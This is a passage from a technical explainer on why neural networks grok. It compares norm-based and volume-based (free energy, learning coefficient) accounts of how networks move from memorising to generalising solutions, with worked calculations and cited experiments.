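Where two flat valleys cross, as with the loss w₁²w₂², the volume has an extra logarithmic factor: V(ε) = 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), with natural logarithms here and below. In general, for small ε,

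V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is 2 for the crossing valleys and 1 for the disc and the strip.

A lower λ guarantees a larger volume only when ε is small enough. If the flat floor of the strip were 0.002 long, the strip's area would be 0.004√ε, which is smaller than the disc's area of πε unless ε is below about 0.0000016. Partly for this reason, Scherlis and Belrose estimate V(ε) itself over a range of tolerances.

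### Free energy and the number of examples

To find a basin's share of the posterior, we add up exp(−nL(w)) over the basin, weighted by the prior. Relative to the minimum, where the loss is L*, this factor stays close to 1 while the extra loss is well below 1/n and becomes negligible once the extra loss is many times 1/n. The sum is therefore roughly exp(−nL*) × V(1/n), or exp(−nL*) × n^(−λ) if we ignore constants and the logarithmic factor. Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

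F ≈ nL* + λ log n.

If the free energies of two basins differ by ΔF, the basin with the lower free energy has the larger share, by odds of exp(ΔF) to one. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) gives the next term, −(m − 1) log log n. An older formula, the Bayesian information criterion, has d/2 in place of λ, which is correct only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) gives a way to estimate the free energy when the loss does not curve upwards in every direction.

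Suppose basin A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and basin B has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 20.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 169 | 188 |
| 2,000 | 276 | 252 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 684 |

A has the larger share at first because it takes up more volume. But the penalty for its higher loss grows in proportion to n, while its advantage in volume grows only with log n, so B overtakes it at about 1,457 examples. The odds shift sharply, from about 200 million to one in favour of A at 1,000 examples to 26 billion to one in favour of B at 2,000.

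In a grokking run, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training set almost perfectly, so their nL* terms are nearly equal and the difference in λ log n matters most. With 3,830 examples, a basin whose λ is lower by 10 has about 7 × 10³⁵ times the other's share of the posterior, if the constants are similar. But n stays the same throughout the run, so a late jump in test accuracy is a different event from a switch between basins as n grows. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to determine which basin the posterior favours and treat when training moves there as a separate question.

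In the standard theory, L is the expected loss over all possible examples. A memorising network has a high expected loss, so with enough data the nL* term alone rules it out. Work on grokking instead calculates λ from the loss on a fixed training set, where memorising also reaches a minimum. The table that a memorising network stores changes whenever the training set grows, and its λ can change too, so putting a larger n into the formula with the same λ does not predict the critical dataset size.

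This difference also limits what a low λ implies about test performance. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the expected generalisation error in the Bayesian setting is λ/n, which would be 0.01 with λ = 10 and n = 1,000 examples. That result concerns a learner that uses the whole posterior, so it does not directly give the test loss of a single network found by gradient descent.

### When an optimiser responds to volume

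For volume to decide the outcome, training has to reach the competing basins and end in each of them with roughly the right frequency. Langevin sampling does this in the long run. It follows

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √2 dB, with U(w) = nL(w) − log ρ(w),

where dB is random noise of equal strength in every direction. As *Math for AI safety* notes, the stationary distribution of this process is the posterior. Reaching it can take extremely long, because the typical time to cross a barrier between two basins grows exponentially with the barrier's height in U.

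Noise can also move a network along a flat valley without changing the minimum loss. With the loss w₁²w₂² again, noise keeps pushing a network in the valley w₂ = 0 away from the valley floor. The walls are steeper where |w₁| is larger, so the typical range of w₂ is proportional to 1/|w₁|. The valley is therefore widest near its crossing with the other valley, w₁ = 0, and the network spends most of its time there. On average, it moves as if a force of strength 1/|w₁| were pulling it towards the crossing. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) derives this kind of drift in a general setting, with a pull that grows without limit near the more degenerate regions.

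Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the most common training method, is noisy because it estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like Langevin sampling if this noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in every direction. In real networks, the noise is stronger in steeper directions. Near a quadratic minimum, the variance of a weight settles at a value proportional to the noise variance divided by the curvature. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the weights spread equally far in steep and flat directions, so their spread does not reflect the shape of the basin.

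*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate and otherwise suitable settings can still approximate the posterior around a single minimum. This doesn't establish how often SGD ends in each of several distant basins. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. It models SGD as settling locally into a tempered posterior, in which a constant multiplies the loss, but only over the regions SGD can reach.

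Gradient descent on the full training set has no batch noise, so without other randomness the starting weights determine the result. The probability of reaching a solution is then the share of starting points that lie in its basin of attraction, the set of points from which training leads to it. This share can differ from the solution's share of the low-loss volume. For example, two valleys can each attract half of the starting points even if the floor of one is ten times as wide as the other's. The volume account therefore requires the two measures to be at least roughly correlated.

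Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly tested how closely training matches the posterior. They trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and recorded its answers on 100 others. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers. They estimated the Bayesian probability of each set with a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to a very wide network. The same few tens of sets accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. The two probabilities for each of these sets usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

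The agreement was similar for several other architectures and optimisers, including Adam. But Pakman and colleagues caution that the approximation relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and does not directly apply to practical networks. Most of the runs also ended as soon as the network made no training errors, the point at which a grokking network has only memorised the training data. If the generalising solution has more volume, then a grokking run is far from the posterior when it first fits the data, and some process must then bring it closer.

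The choice of optimiser may matter more in grokking experiments, most of which use AdamW, an adaptive method. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods partly undo the effect of volume. A method that takes equal-sized steps in function space, however far the weights move, would remove some of the advantage that simple functions get from their larger regions. They offer this as a possible but untested explanation of why adaptive methods often generalise worse than SGD.

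### Is volume an explanation or a consequence?

Pakman and colleagues object that volume is not an independent explanation. They attribute the large volume of generalising solutions to simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions. They also call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation, because whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as on the network and its training set.

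Generalising does not itself make a region of weight space large. If we changed the correct answers on the held-out sums to arbitrary ones, the region that computes addition would stay the same size but would no longer be the one that generalises. Simple functions have large regions, and they generalise when the rule behind the data is also simple.

The objection is convincing against the claim that good solutions have more volume because they are good. It is weaker when we compare functions specified in advance, such as addition and the many functions that match the training sums but give arbitrary answers elsewhere, because their volumes do not depend on the test set. A function's volume under the starting distribution is P(f), which the simplicity bound limits, so the two explanations are compatible here. The bound suggests why a short rule might have a large region, but its constants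 and its measure of complexity are too loose to give the ratio between the volumes of two regions in a particular network. To find that ratio, we have to measure or calculate the volumes themselves.

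## Where the norm and volume arguments agree and where their predictions part

The norm and volume accounts can both follow from the same calculation. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, a basin's free energy has one term for norm and another for volume, and each account is based on one of them.

### One formula with two terms

Suppose the prior gives every weight the same variance, 1/τ. The number τ is the prior's precision, and a larger τ keeps the weights closer to zero. The posterior density at w is then proportional to exp(−C(w)), where

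C(w) = nL(w) + (τ/2)||w||².

The first part is the training loss summed over all n examples, and the second has the same form as a weight decay penalty. In each basin, let w* be the point where C is lowest, and let hᵢ be the curvature of the average loss L at w* in direction i. A step of length u from w* in that direction raises C by ½(nhᵢ + τ)u². The posterior is therefore a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(nhᵢ + τ), while the prior's standard deviation is 1/√τ. Their ratio, (1 + nhᵢ/τ)^(−1/2), is roughly the fraction of the prior's width that still fits the data.

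The basin's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−C(w*)) multiplied by these fractions for all directions. Taking minus the logarithm gives its free energy:

F ≈ nL(w*) + (τ/2)||w*||² + ½ Σ ln(1 + nhᵢ/τ).

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* derives the same result in slightly different notation. If two basins have equal training loss, only the last two terms can differ between them. The norm account includes only the first of these terms, and the volume account includes only the second. A direction in which the loss is flat adds nothing to the volume term, because the data do not narrow the range of weights along it.

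*Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* already combined norm and volume in a free energy, which is an error term plus a weight decay term proportional to the squared length of the weight vectors, minus an entropy. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given error and length.

The formula assumes that each basin is a quadratic bowl. Cullen and colleagues warn that such approximations can fail in neural networks. For example, the formula adds nothing for a single weight with loss w⁴, but the exact calculation with n = 10,000 and τ = 1 adds about 2.6. That is more than half of the 4.6 that a direction with a curvature of 1 would add. For a fixed prior and large n, the general replacement for the volume term is the LLC term, λ log n, which *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) identifies as the leading term for a model's complexity.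 In a quadratic bowl, the two terms grow at the same rate as n increases.

### When norm and volume favour different solutions

Consider two solutions with equal training loss. Solution A has a squared norm of 1,000, and the data constrain it in 400 directions. Solution B has a squared norm of 2,000, but the data constrain it in only 200 directions. Suppose nh is 10,000 in each constrained direction and zero in the others. The norm account favours A, and the volume account favours B.

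| Precision τ | A: norm + volume | B: norm + volume | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 + 1,842 = 2,342 | 1,000 + 921 = 1,921 | B |
| 1.73 | 865 + 1,732 = 2,597 | 1,730 + 866 = 2,596 | Nearly equal |
| 10 | 5,000 + 1,382 = 6,382 | 10,000 + 691 = 10,691 | A |

The crossover is sharp. At τ = 1, the difference of 421 favors B by about 10¹⁸³ to one. Moving τ by 0.01 from the exact crossover favors one solution by more than 200 to one. The table assumes that the solutions stay the same as τ changes, but in a real network a tighter prior would also shrink the weights and alter the curvatures.

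It also compares only two basins. Volumes add, so if there are many basins like A, their combined free energy is lower than A's by the logarithm of their number. About 10¹⁸³ of them would cancel B's advantage at τ = 1, which is far fewer than the number of ways to complete a partly known addition table. The number of memorising solutions therefore matters a great deal for the volume account, though it doesn't affect which solution has the lowest norm.

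### Order n against order log n

Varma and colleagues write the training objective as the average loss plus (α/2)||w||². Multiplying by n gives nL + (αn/2)||w||², which matches C if

τ = αn.

A fixed weight decay coefficient therefore corresponds to a prior that tightens with every added example. The norm term becomes (αn/2)||w*||², which grows in proportion to n. In the volume term, n cancels out, leaving ½ Σ ln(1 + hᵢ/α), because the prior and the posterior narrow at the same rate. If the prior stays fixed instead, the norm term is constant and the volume term grows with log n. So the volume term grows at most with log n, while the norm term can grow in proportion to n.

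More data can therefore have opposite effects on the same two solutions. The next table gives the free energies of A and B when h = 1 in every constrained direction and the solutions do not change as n grows.

| Training examples | Fixed prior, τ = 1 | Fixed weight decay, α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A 2,342, B 1,921 | A 2,342, B 1,921 |
| 20,000 | A 2,481, B 1,990 | A 2,842, B 2,921 |
| 100,000 | A 2,803, B 2,151 | A 6,842, B 10,921 |

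With a fixed prior, B's lead keeps growing. With fixed weight decay, A overtakes B at about 18,400 examples.

Standard singular learning theory uses a fixed prior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states that the prior then affects the free energy only through terms of constant order, although these can be significant when n is small. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out how significant they are for a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and reconstructs them. The weight vectors of five inputs form a regular pentagon in one of the network's solutions, and those of all six form a hexagon in another.

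The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 against 0.069), but a higher λ (8.5 against 7) and a larger half squared norm (6.4 against 3.6). With a fixed prior of τ = 1, Chen and colleagues predict that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 examples. Without the norm term, the same equation gives about 445. For another pair of solutions, they report 380 examples with the norm term and 327 without it. In both cases, the norm term delays the switch but does not change its direction.

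A fixed weight decay coefficient α could prevent the switch. The hexagon saves about 0.0206 in loss per example but adds 2.75α to the penalty per example. If α is above about 0.0075, the pentagon has both the lower penalised loss and the lower λ, so no amount of data would favour the hexagon. This calculation ignores how the penalty would change the two shapes.

A fixed α is not always best. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, describe AdamW's weights as a running average of recent updates, with a timescale set by the learning rate and the weight decay. They found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. If the learning rate and batch size are also constant, the best α is proportional to 1/n, which keeps αn constant. This only loosely matches a fixed prior, because AdamW's decay is not equivalent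 to a squared-norm penalty.

### A switch that both accounts predict

Norm and volume often favour the same solution. One reason is that a large margin leaves room for the weights to vary. Suppose a linear classifier labels inputs by the sign of w·x, where w has length 1 and no input is longer than 1. If every training example is on the correct side by at least γ, any change to w shorter than γ leaves them all correctly classified, so w is at the centre of an error-free ball of radius γ. With 100 weights, doubling γ makes the ball's volume 2¹⁰⁰ times larger. The full error-free region can be much larger than the ball, so this does not prove that the solution with the largest margin has the most volume.

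Memorising can also become less favoured under both accounts as the training set grows, because each stored example needs extra norm and may also fix the values of weights that were previously free. Both accounts can therefore predict a switch from memorising to generalising at some dataset size, so observing such a switch is not enough to tell them apart.

The size at which it happens could be more informative. Suppose each memorised example adds 1 unit of squared norm and one constrained direction, while the generalising solution has a squared norm of 1,500 and 500 constrained directions. All constrained directions have a curvature of 1. The norm term alone puts the critical dataset size at 1,500, and the volume term alone puts it at 500. Neither number depends on α. When both terms count, the critical size does depend on it:

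- With α = 0.001, it is about 577.
- With α = 0.01, it is about 1,227.
- With α = 0.1, it is about 1,484.

The numbers are only illustrative. A weight that affects a single stored example, for instance, would have a curvature that falls as 1/n, which would favour memorising somewhat more. But the pattern helps in interpreting experiments. A critical size that stays constant as weight decay varies would fit Varma and colleagues' prediction, but it would also fit selection by volume alone, or a mixture in which weight decay is strong enough for the norm term to dominate. A shift would suggest that both terms matter, unless it came from the change in logit size that stronger weight decay also causes.

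### Infinite volumes and the Gaussian measure

So far, the volume term has measured each basin relative to a Gaussian prior. A uniform measure would not depend on norm, but it would give many regions infinite volume.

A network with two positive weights shows why. Its output for a positive input x is w₁w₂x, so only the product of the weights matters. Suppose the loss is low whenever w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. The allowed range of w₂ then has width 0.2/w₁, which shrinks as w₁ increases. Between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, the low-loss region has an area of 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46. Each further factor of ten in w₁ adds the same area, so the total area is infinite.

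Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number a and dividing the second layer's by a leaves every output unchanged. If the layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, this rescaling multiplies the volume of a small box of low-loss settings around a minimum by a^(n₁−n₂). When n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable choice of a makes the volume arbitrarily large. When they are equal, the volume stays the same, but repeated rescaling produces infinitely many separate boxes, whose total volume is infinite. Every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers therefore lies in a low-loss region of infinite volume, so uniform volume cannot rank these minima.

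Another, simpler cause is that some inputs go unused. Scherlis and Belrose studied a network that reads handwritten digits and found several pixels that none of their validation images used. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without changing the network's behaviour on those images.

Scherlis and Belrose's remedy is to replace uniform volume with the region's probability under the Gaussian distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. That probability cannot exceed 1. In the two-weight example with τ = 1, the region where the product is between 0.9 and 1.1 has a probability of about 1.3%.

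Weighting by the Gaussian makes the volume depend on norm. Consider a second function whose product must be between 3.9 and 4.1. Its uniform area is about 0.46 for every factor of ten in w₁, the same as the first function's. But the smallest squared norm that gives a product of 4 is 8, compared with 2 for a product of 1. Under the Gaussian, the second region is about 38 times less likely than the first. The larger norm accounts for a factor of e³, or about 20. Most of the rest is because the second region is half as wide at its closest point to zero.

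Scherlis and Belrose also express the comparison as a description length. Suppose someone wants to specify a neighbourhood of weight settings to a receiver who knows the starting distribution but not the trained network. If the neighbourhood is A, the network has N weights, and the starting distribution is a Gaussian with covariance Σ, the length is

(N/2) ln 2π + ½ ln|Σ| + ½E[wᵀΣ⁻¹w] − ln vol(A).

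The average E is over points spread uniformly through A, and the units are nats. The first two terms are the same for every neighbourhood. If each starting weight has variance 1/τ, the third term is τ/2 times the average squared norm, and the fourth term is minus the logarithm of the uniform volume. A neighbourhood therefore has a short description if it is large, close to zero, or both.

This formula spreads points evenly over A, so it overstates the description length when A has very long flat directions. For example, if one weight has no effect, A includes all its values from −10 to 10, and its starting variance is 1, the weight adds 14.6 to the description length, even though nearly all its starting values are already in that range. If the description length is instead minus the logarithm of A's Gaussian probability, the weight adds almost nothing.

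The precision here comes from the starting distribution, so the norm term is present even in a network trained without weight decay. Unlike the penalty from a fixed α, the norm term does not grow with the number of examples. If a generalising network has more Gaussian volume than a memorising one, the difference could come from a smaller norm, a wider region or both, and measuring the two terms separately would show which.

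### Training with less noise

The posterior balances norm and volume in fixed proportions, but an optimiser may not. As *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* puts it, the gradient drives training towards deep minima and noise drives it towards broad ones. A temperature, T, is a simple way to vary the noise. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) defines the posterior at temperature T by raising the product of likelihood and prior to the power 1/T. Each basin's free energy, multiplied by T and without constants that are the same for every basin, becomes

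nL(w*) + (τ/2)||w*||² + (T/2) Σ ln(1 + nhᵢ/τ).

Lowering the temperature T shrinks only the volume term. In the comparison of A and B, the volume term makes B favoured at τ = 1 and T = 1, but A is favoured once T falls below about 0.54. At T = 0, only the loss and norm terms remain.

The temperature applies to the prior as well as the likelihood. If it applied only to the likelihood, halving T would be equivalent to doubling n with a fixed prior, which would increase B's lead from 421 to 490.

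Temperature also changes the norm of a typical network. Each flat direction adds about T/τ to the expected squared norm. With 10,000 weights, τ = 1 and T = 1, a typical draw from B's basin has a squared norm of about 11,800, of which 9,800 comes from the flat directions, which do not affect the fit. Lowering T to 0.1 reduces the total to about 2,980, but the total cannot fall below 2,000, the squared norm at w*. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes this pattern in a Bayesian neural network, where lowering the temperature reduced the norm, but only up to a point. A network's total norm is therefore a poor guide to its efficiency when training is noisy.

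Ordinary training without noise differs slightly from the zero-temperature limit, which in theory selects the lowest penalised loss in the whole parameter space. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* notes that setting the temperature to exactly zero instead gives a deep ensemble, a collection of networks trained separately. Each network can end in a different basin, depending on its starting weights. Removing noise therefore removes the volume term, but a large basin may still attract more of the starting points.

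### Predictions that can separate the accounts

These calculations give clear predictions for a learner that samples from the posterior. *Math for AI safety* calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Experiments have to test each account's claims about training directly, and some of the obvious tests are less decisive than they look.

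The norm account can still favor the more efficient circuit when the weight norm is held fixed. The penalty is then the same for every solution, but the more efficient circuit produces larger logits at that norm, so it has a lower training loss. Among solutions with large logits, this advantage fades, so volume could matter more. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, networks grokked at whatever norm the experimenters imposed. This is evidence that grokking doesn't require a particular norm, but it isn't evidence against efficiency.

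A high norm in a generalising network can be equally ambiguous. *When Data Falls Short* reports runs in which the norm rises relative to each network's own starting weights, whereas the norm account compares the network with a memorising solution that reaches the same training loss.

Random sampling comes closest to isolating volume, because no optimiser is involved. Sampling the weights from a Gaussian keeps their norm nearly constant, though it does not remove the effect of norm completely. With 10,000 weights of variance 1, almost every draw has a norm within about 2% of 100, but a more efficient function may still be easier to hit by chance at that norm.

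The table gives the predictions of each account taken alone, with volume measured uniformly or under a fixed prior. It assumes that both norm and volume favour the generalising solution once there is enough data.

| Condition | Norm account | Volume account | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | Generalising wins once memorising needs more norm | Generalising wins once all memorising solutions together have less volume | **Yes**, a switch at some dataset size, though the sizes may differ |
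| Stronger weight decay | Faster switch at the same critical dataset size | Same critical dataset size, with no prediction about speed | **Yes** for the critical size |
| No weight decay | At most a slow switch, from gradient descent's own bias towards large margins | Same preference as with weight decay | No |
| Noiseless full-batch training | Weight decay can still cause a switch | No noise to move between basins, so the starting weights decide | No |
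| Norm held fixed | The more efficient circuit wins through lower loss | The solution with the most volume at that norm wins | **Yes**, if the efficient circuit also has more volume |
| High-norm generalising networks | Favoured only if memorising would need even more norm for the same loss | Favoured if their region is large enough, whatever their norm | No |
| Random sampling of interpolating networks | No reason to expect generalisation, since nothing penalises norm | Most samples generalise | No |

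## What moves a network from the memorising to the generalising solution

Comparing norms or volumes can show which solution is favoured, but not how a network reaches it. Once the network has memorised its training set, the loss is low and the gradient is weak. The norm account relies on weight decay to pull the weights steadily in one direction. The volume account usually relies on noise to move them randomly until they reach the largest region. These processes should take different amounts of time, and that time should depend differently on the training settings.

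### A slow slide towards smaller weights

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. With weight decay of strength α, the weights follow

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − αw.

Boursier and colleagues proved that this motion splits into two phases as α approaches zero. At first the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay and reach a connected set of solutions where the gradient is zero. After a time of order 1/α, they begin to slide along this set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. The loss is constant along the set, so the gradient does not oppose this movement. Weight decay also pulls the weights off the set, but that raises the loss, so the gradient pushes them back.

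The proof needs three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth and belongs to a broad class of well-behaved functions, which includes polynomials and exponentials.
- Without weight decay, the weights would stay bounded.
- The solutions form a smooth surface of local minima, and the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction off the surface.

The second assumption excludes most grokking experiments, because they use cross-entropy, under which the weights would grow forever without weight decay. The third excludes points where flat valleys cross, such as the origin for the loss w₁²w₂².

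The theorem is only about optimisation, so it does not imply that test loss improves. It also does not guarantee the smallest norm overall, because the weights can stop at any point where small moves along the set no longer reduce the norm to first order.

### Fitting uv = 1

A model with two weights and the loss ½(uv − 1)² shows both phases. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = −(uv − 1)v − αu and dv/dt = −(uv − 1)u − αv.

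Multiplying the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v, then subtracting, cancels the loss terms:

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2α(u² − v²).

Without weight decay, u² − v² never changes, so the starting weights determine which solution training finds. With weight decay, this difference shrinks exponentially at the rate 2α. The table shows a run that starts at u = 4, v = 0 with α = 0.001.

| Time | u | v | Squared norm |
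|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 16.1 |
| 500 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.0 |

The model fits uv = 1 within one unit of time, then takes about 2,000 more units to approach the solution with the smallest norm, u = v = 1. During this second stage, uv stays within about 0.001 of 1, so the training loss barely changes.

The solutions also include a second curve, on which both weights are negative, and the slide cannot cross from one curve to the other. Similarly, a memorising network can slide to a generalising solution only if a path of low-loss settings connects the two.

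### Regression experiments

The two-weight model is the smallest case of matrix completion, in which a model fills in a partly known table with a product of two matrices. Boursier and colleagues generated a 20 × 20 table of rank 3, meaning it can be built from three patterns of rows and columns. They showed the model half of the entries and trained with α = 0.001. By about time 1 the model fitted those entries, but its table contained many large unwanted patterns. From around time 100, all but three patterns began to shrink, and by about time 10,000 the model had recovered the whole table.

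They also trained a network with 100 ReLU units on ten points from a curve made of three such units. It fitted the points almost perfectly by time 1, but took until about time 100,000 to match the curve between them much better. ReLU units are not smooth, so the theorem doesn't cover this network, but the norm fell steadily during the delay.

### Large starting weights and a sharp switch

Kaifeng Lyu, Jikai Jin and colleagues proved a related result in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. Their result covers classification as well as regression, but only for smooth homogeneous networks with large starting weights, small weight decay and outputs that start at zero.

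Suppose the starting weights are R times a fixed vector and the network is homogeneous of order L. A small change in the direction of the weights then changes the outputs in proportion to R^L, so when R is large, a tiny change in direction is enough to fit the training data. The network behaves like a linear model with fixed features (a kernel predictor) over such a small change, and it may generalise badly.

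Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights to a length of about Re^(−αt). Near time (ln R)/α, the length is close to 1 and the multiplier is gone, so the network must change the direction of its weights a lot to fit the data. Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved that the network still acts as a kernel predictor slightly before this time. Slightly after it, the network is close to a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest norm or the largest margin. As R grows, the switch takes up a fraction of the total wait that shrinks towards zero.

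The example was a 97 × 97 multiplication table with 5% of the entries visible. In the kernel phase, the model filled the unseen entries with zeros. It fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million steps. With R = 10, α = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is reasonably close for a result that is exact only in the limit of large R.

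The same process can also make a network generalise worse. Lyu, Jin and colleagues built a classification task on which the kernel predictor generalises better than the solution with the largest margin. Test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "misgrokking".

### How long the slide takes

A step of gradient descent advances time by the learning rate, η, so a slide that takes a time of order 1/α takes about 1/(ηα) steps. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the wait more exactly for models that are linear in their weights, trained on the full dataset with squared loss. Some changes to the weights affect the outputs on unseen inputs but not on the training examples. The loss cannot correct errors in these directions, so only weight decay removes what remains there from the starting weights. With momentum,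 which carries over a fraction β of each step to the next, the number of steps is about

((1 − β)/(ηα)) × ln(starting error / tolerated error).

The factor 1 − β disappears if the optimiser applies weight decay separately from momentum, as AdamW does. In a modular addition experiment, Kim found that the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηα).

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between memorising and generalising across 293 runs on modular arithmetic and another small task. The delay was inversely proportional to weight decay and to the learning rate, and it grew with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared weight norms after memorising and after generalising. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) found that in one-layer transformers trained with AdamW, the squared norm usually fell exponentially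 during the delay. It fell at only about a quarter of the rate that weight decay alone would produce, probably because the loss gradient opposed the shrinkage.

This timing fits the norm account but doesn't prove that a network is replacing one circuit with another. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features, which learn no new internal mechanism, have the same 1/(ηα) delay. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), weight decay instead sets how fast new features grow, which also makes the delay proportional to 1/α.

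### Wandering until the network finds the larger region

*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025) explains the delay between memorising and generalising without appealing to weight decay. It models training as Langevin dynamics, so after memorising, the network moves at random among zero-loss solutions, which form narrow ravines and wide valleys. The network spends most of its time in the valleys because they take up more volume. Kozyrev assumes that the generalising solution is probably in such a valley.

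Noise and weight decay can push the weights in the same direction. In the two-weight model, the curvature across the curve uv = 1 is u² + v², so the low-loss valley is widest where the norm is smallest. If the noise has temperature T, its average effect is like adding (T/2) ln(u² + v²) to the loss, while weight decay adds (α/2)(u² + v²). The two effects are equally strong when u² + v² = T/α, and weight decay is stronger at larger norms. We could not tell which was responsible just by watching the weights move towards u = v = 1.

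Noise can cause grokking in a regression task without weight decay, which Boursier and colleagues believed to be impossible. Lyu, Jin and colleagues describe a proof for a simple network trained with fresh random noise added to the correct answers at every step. With learning rate η, the network fits the data in roughly 1/η steps and then drifts towards flatter solutions over about 1/η² steps. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the fitting time and quadruple the drift time.

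### Is the grokking time the square of the memorising time?

Kozyrev's best-known inference is that the grokking time, measured in steps, is the square of the memorising time if the network travels a similar distance in each phase. While it memorises, the network moves in a consistent direction, so the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Afterwards it follows a random walk, so the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. He supports this with Power and colleagues' division run, which took about 10³ steps to memorise and 10⁶ to generalise.

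That run suits the argument because it used no weight decay. But the square follows only if a random step is about as long as a memorising step. If random steps were ten times shorter, the wait would be a hundred times longer, or 10⁸ steps. Changing the batch size changes the size of the random steps, so the exact square cannot hold for every batch size.

Other runs do not follow it:

| Experiment | Steps to memorise | Steps to generalise | Predicted by squaring |
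|---|---|---|---|
| Division, Power and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Addition, Varma and colleagues | 200 | 6,000 | 40,000 |
| Addition, Lyu, Jin and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Multiplication table, Lyu, Jin and colleagues | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The last three experiments used weight decay and no random batches, so they rule out a general square law but don't test whether noise was responsible in the division run. Power and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for the table of rearrangements of five objects. Memorising took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so under the square law generalising would take at least a million, but the networks generalised within 500,000. As the training set shrank, the memorising time tended to fall but the grokking time rose steeply, whereas under the square law both would fall.

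Kozyrev explains the effect of data with a different formula, borrowed from chemistry. In this formula, the wait before the network generalises is proportional to the volume of the region it wanders in at first, divided by the volume of the passage it must find. He assumes that each new example removes a fixed fraction of the starting region but barely changes the passage, so the wait falls exponentially as the dataset grows.

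The observed wait falls exponentially as examples are added, but far too slowly for this version of the argument. The table has 120 possible answers, so a memorising network gets an unseen entry right about once in 120 tries. Each added example should therefore remove about 119/120 of the memorising region and cut the wait by a factor of 120. In the experiment, adding 144 examples, or one percentage point of the table, cut the wait by only about a third. The formula could still work if the passage shrank almost as fast as the memorising region, but the small difference between the two rates would then need a separate explanation.

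*Predator-Prey Model* (2025) also reports an exponential fall with dataset size in numerical experiments, though one of its training methods showed no clear dependence.

### Barriers and the effect of noise

A network may also have to cross a barrier of higher loss. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested this in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, using a three-layer linear network of 170 weights that had two patterns to learn. They started it at a local minimum where it had learned only one. It stayed there for about 5,500 epochs before it suddenly learned the other, whereas a network with random starting weights learned both in about 10 epochs.

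When Ersoy and Wiesner plotted the logarithm of the escape time against B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate, the result was close to a straight line, the standard pattern for noise-driven escape. However, they varied only the learning rate, so the effect of batch size is a prediction. The network also had no memorising solution to escape from. The experiment shows that noise can end a long plateau, but not that it does so in modular arithmetic. Ersoy and Wiesner also discuss proposals that grokking involves an entropy barrier, which is a shortage of paths rather than a rise in loss. One later study looked for such a barrier and did not find it.

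The next table compares the simplest version of each mechanism. It assumes that gradient noise comes only from random batches.

| Change | Slide under weight decay | Random walk over a flat set | Escape over a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
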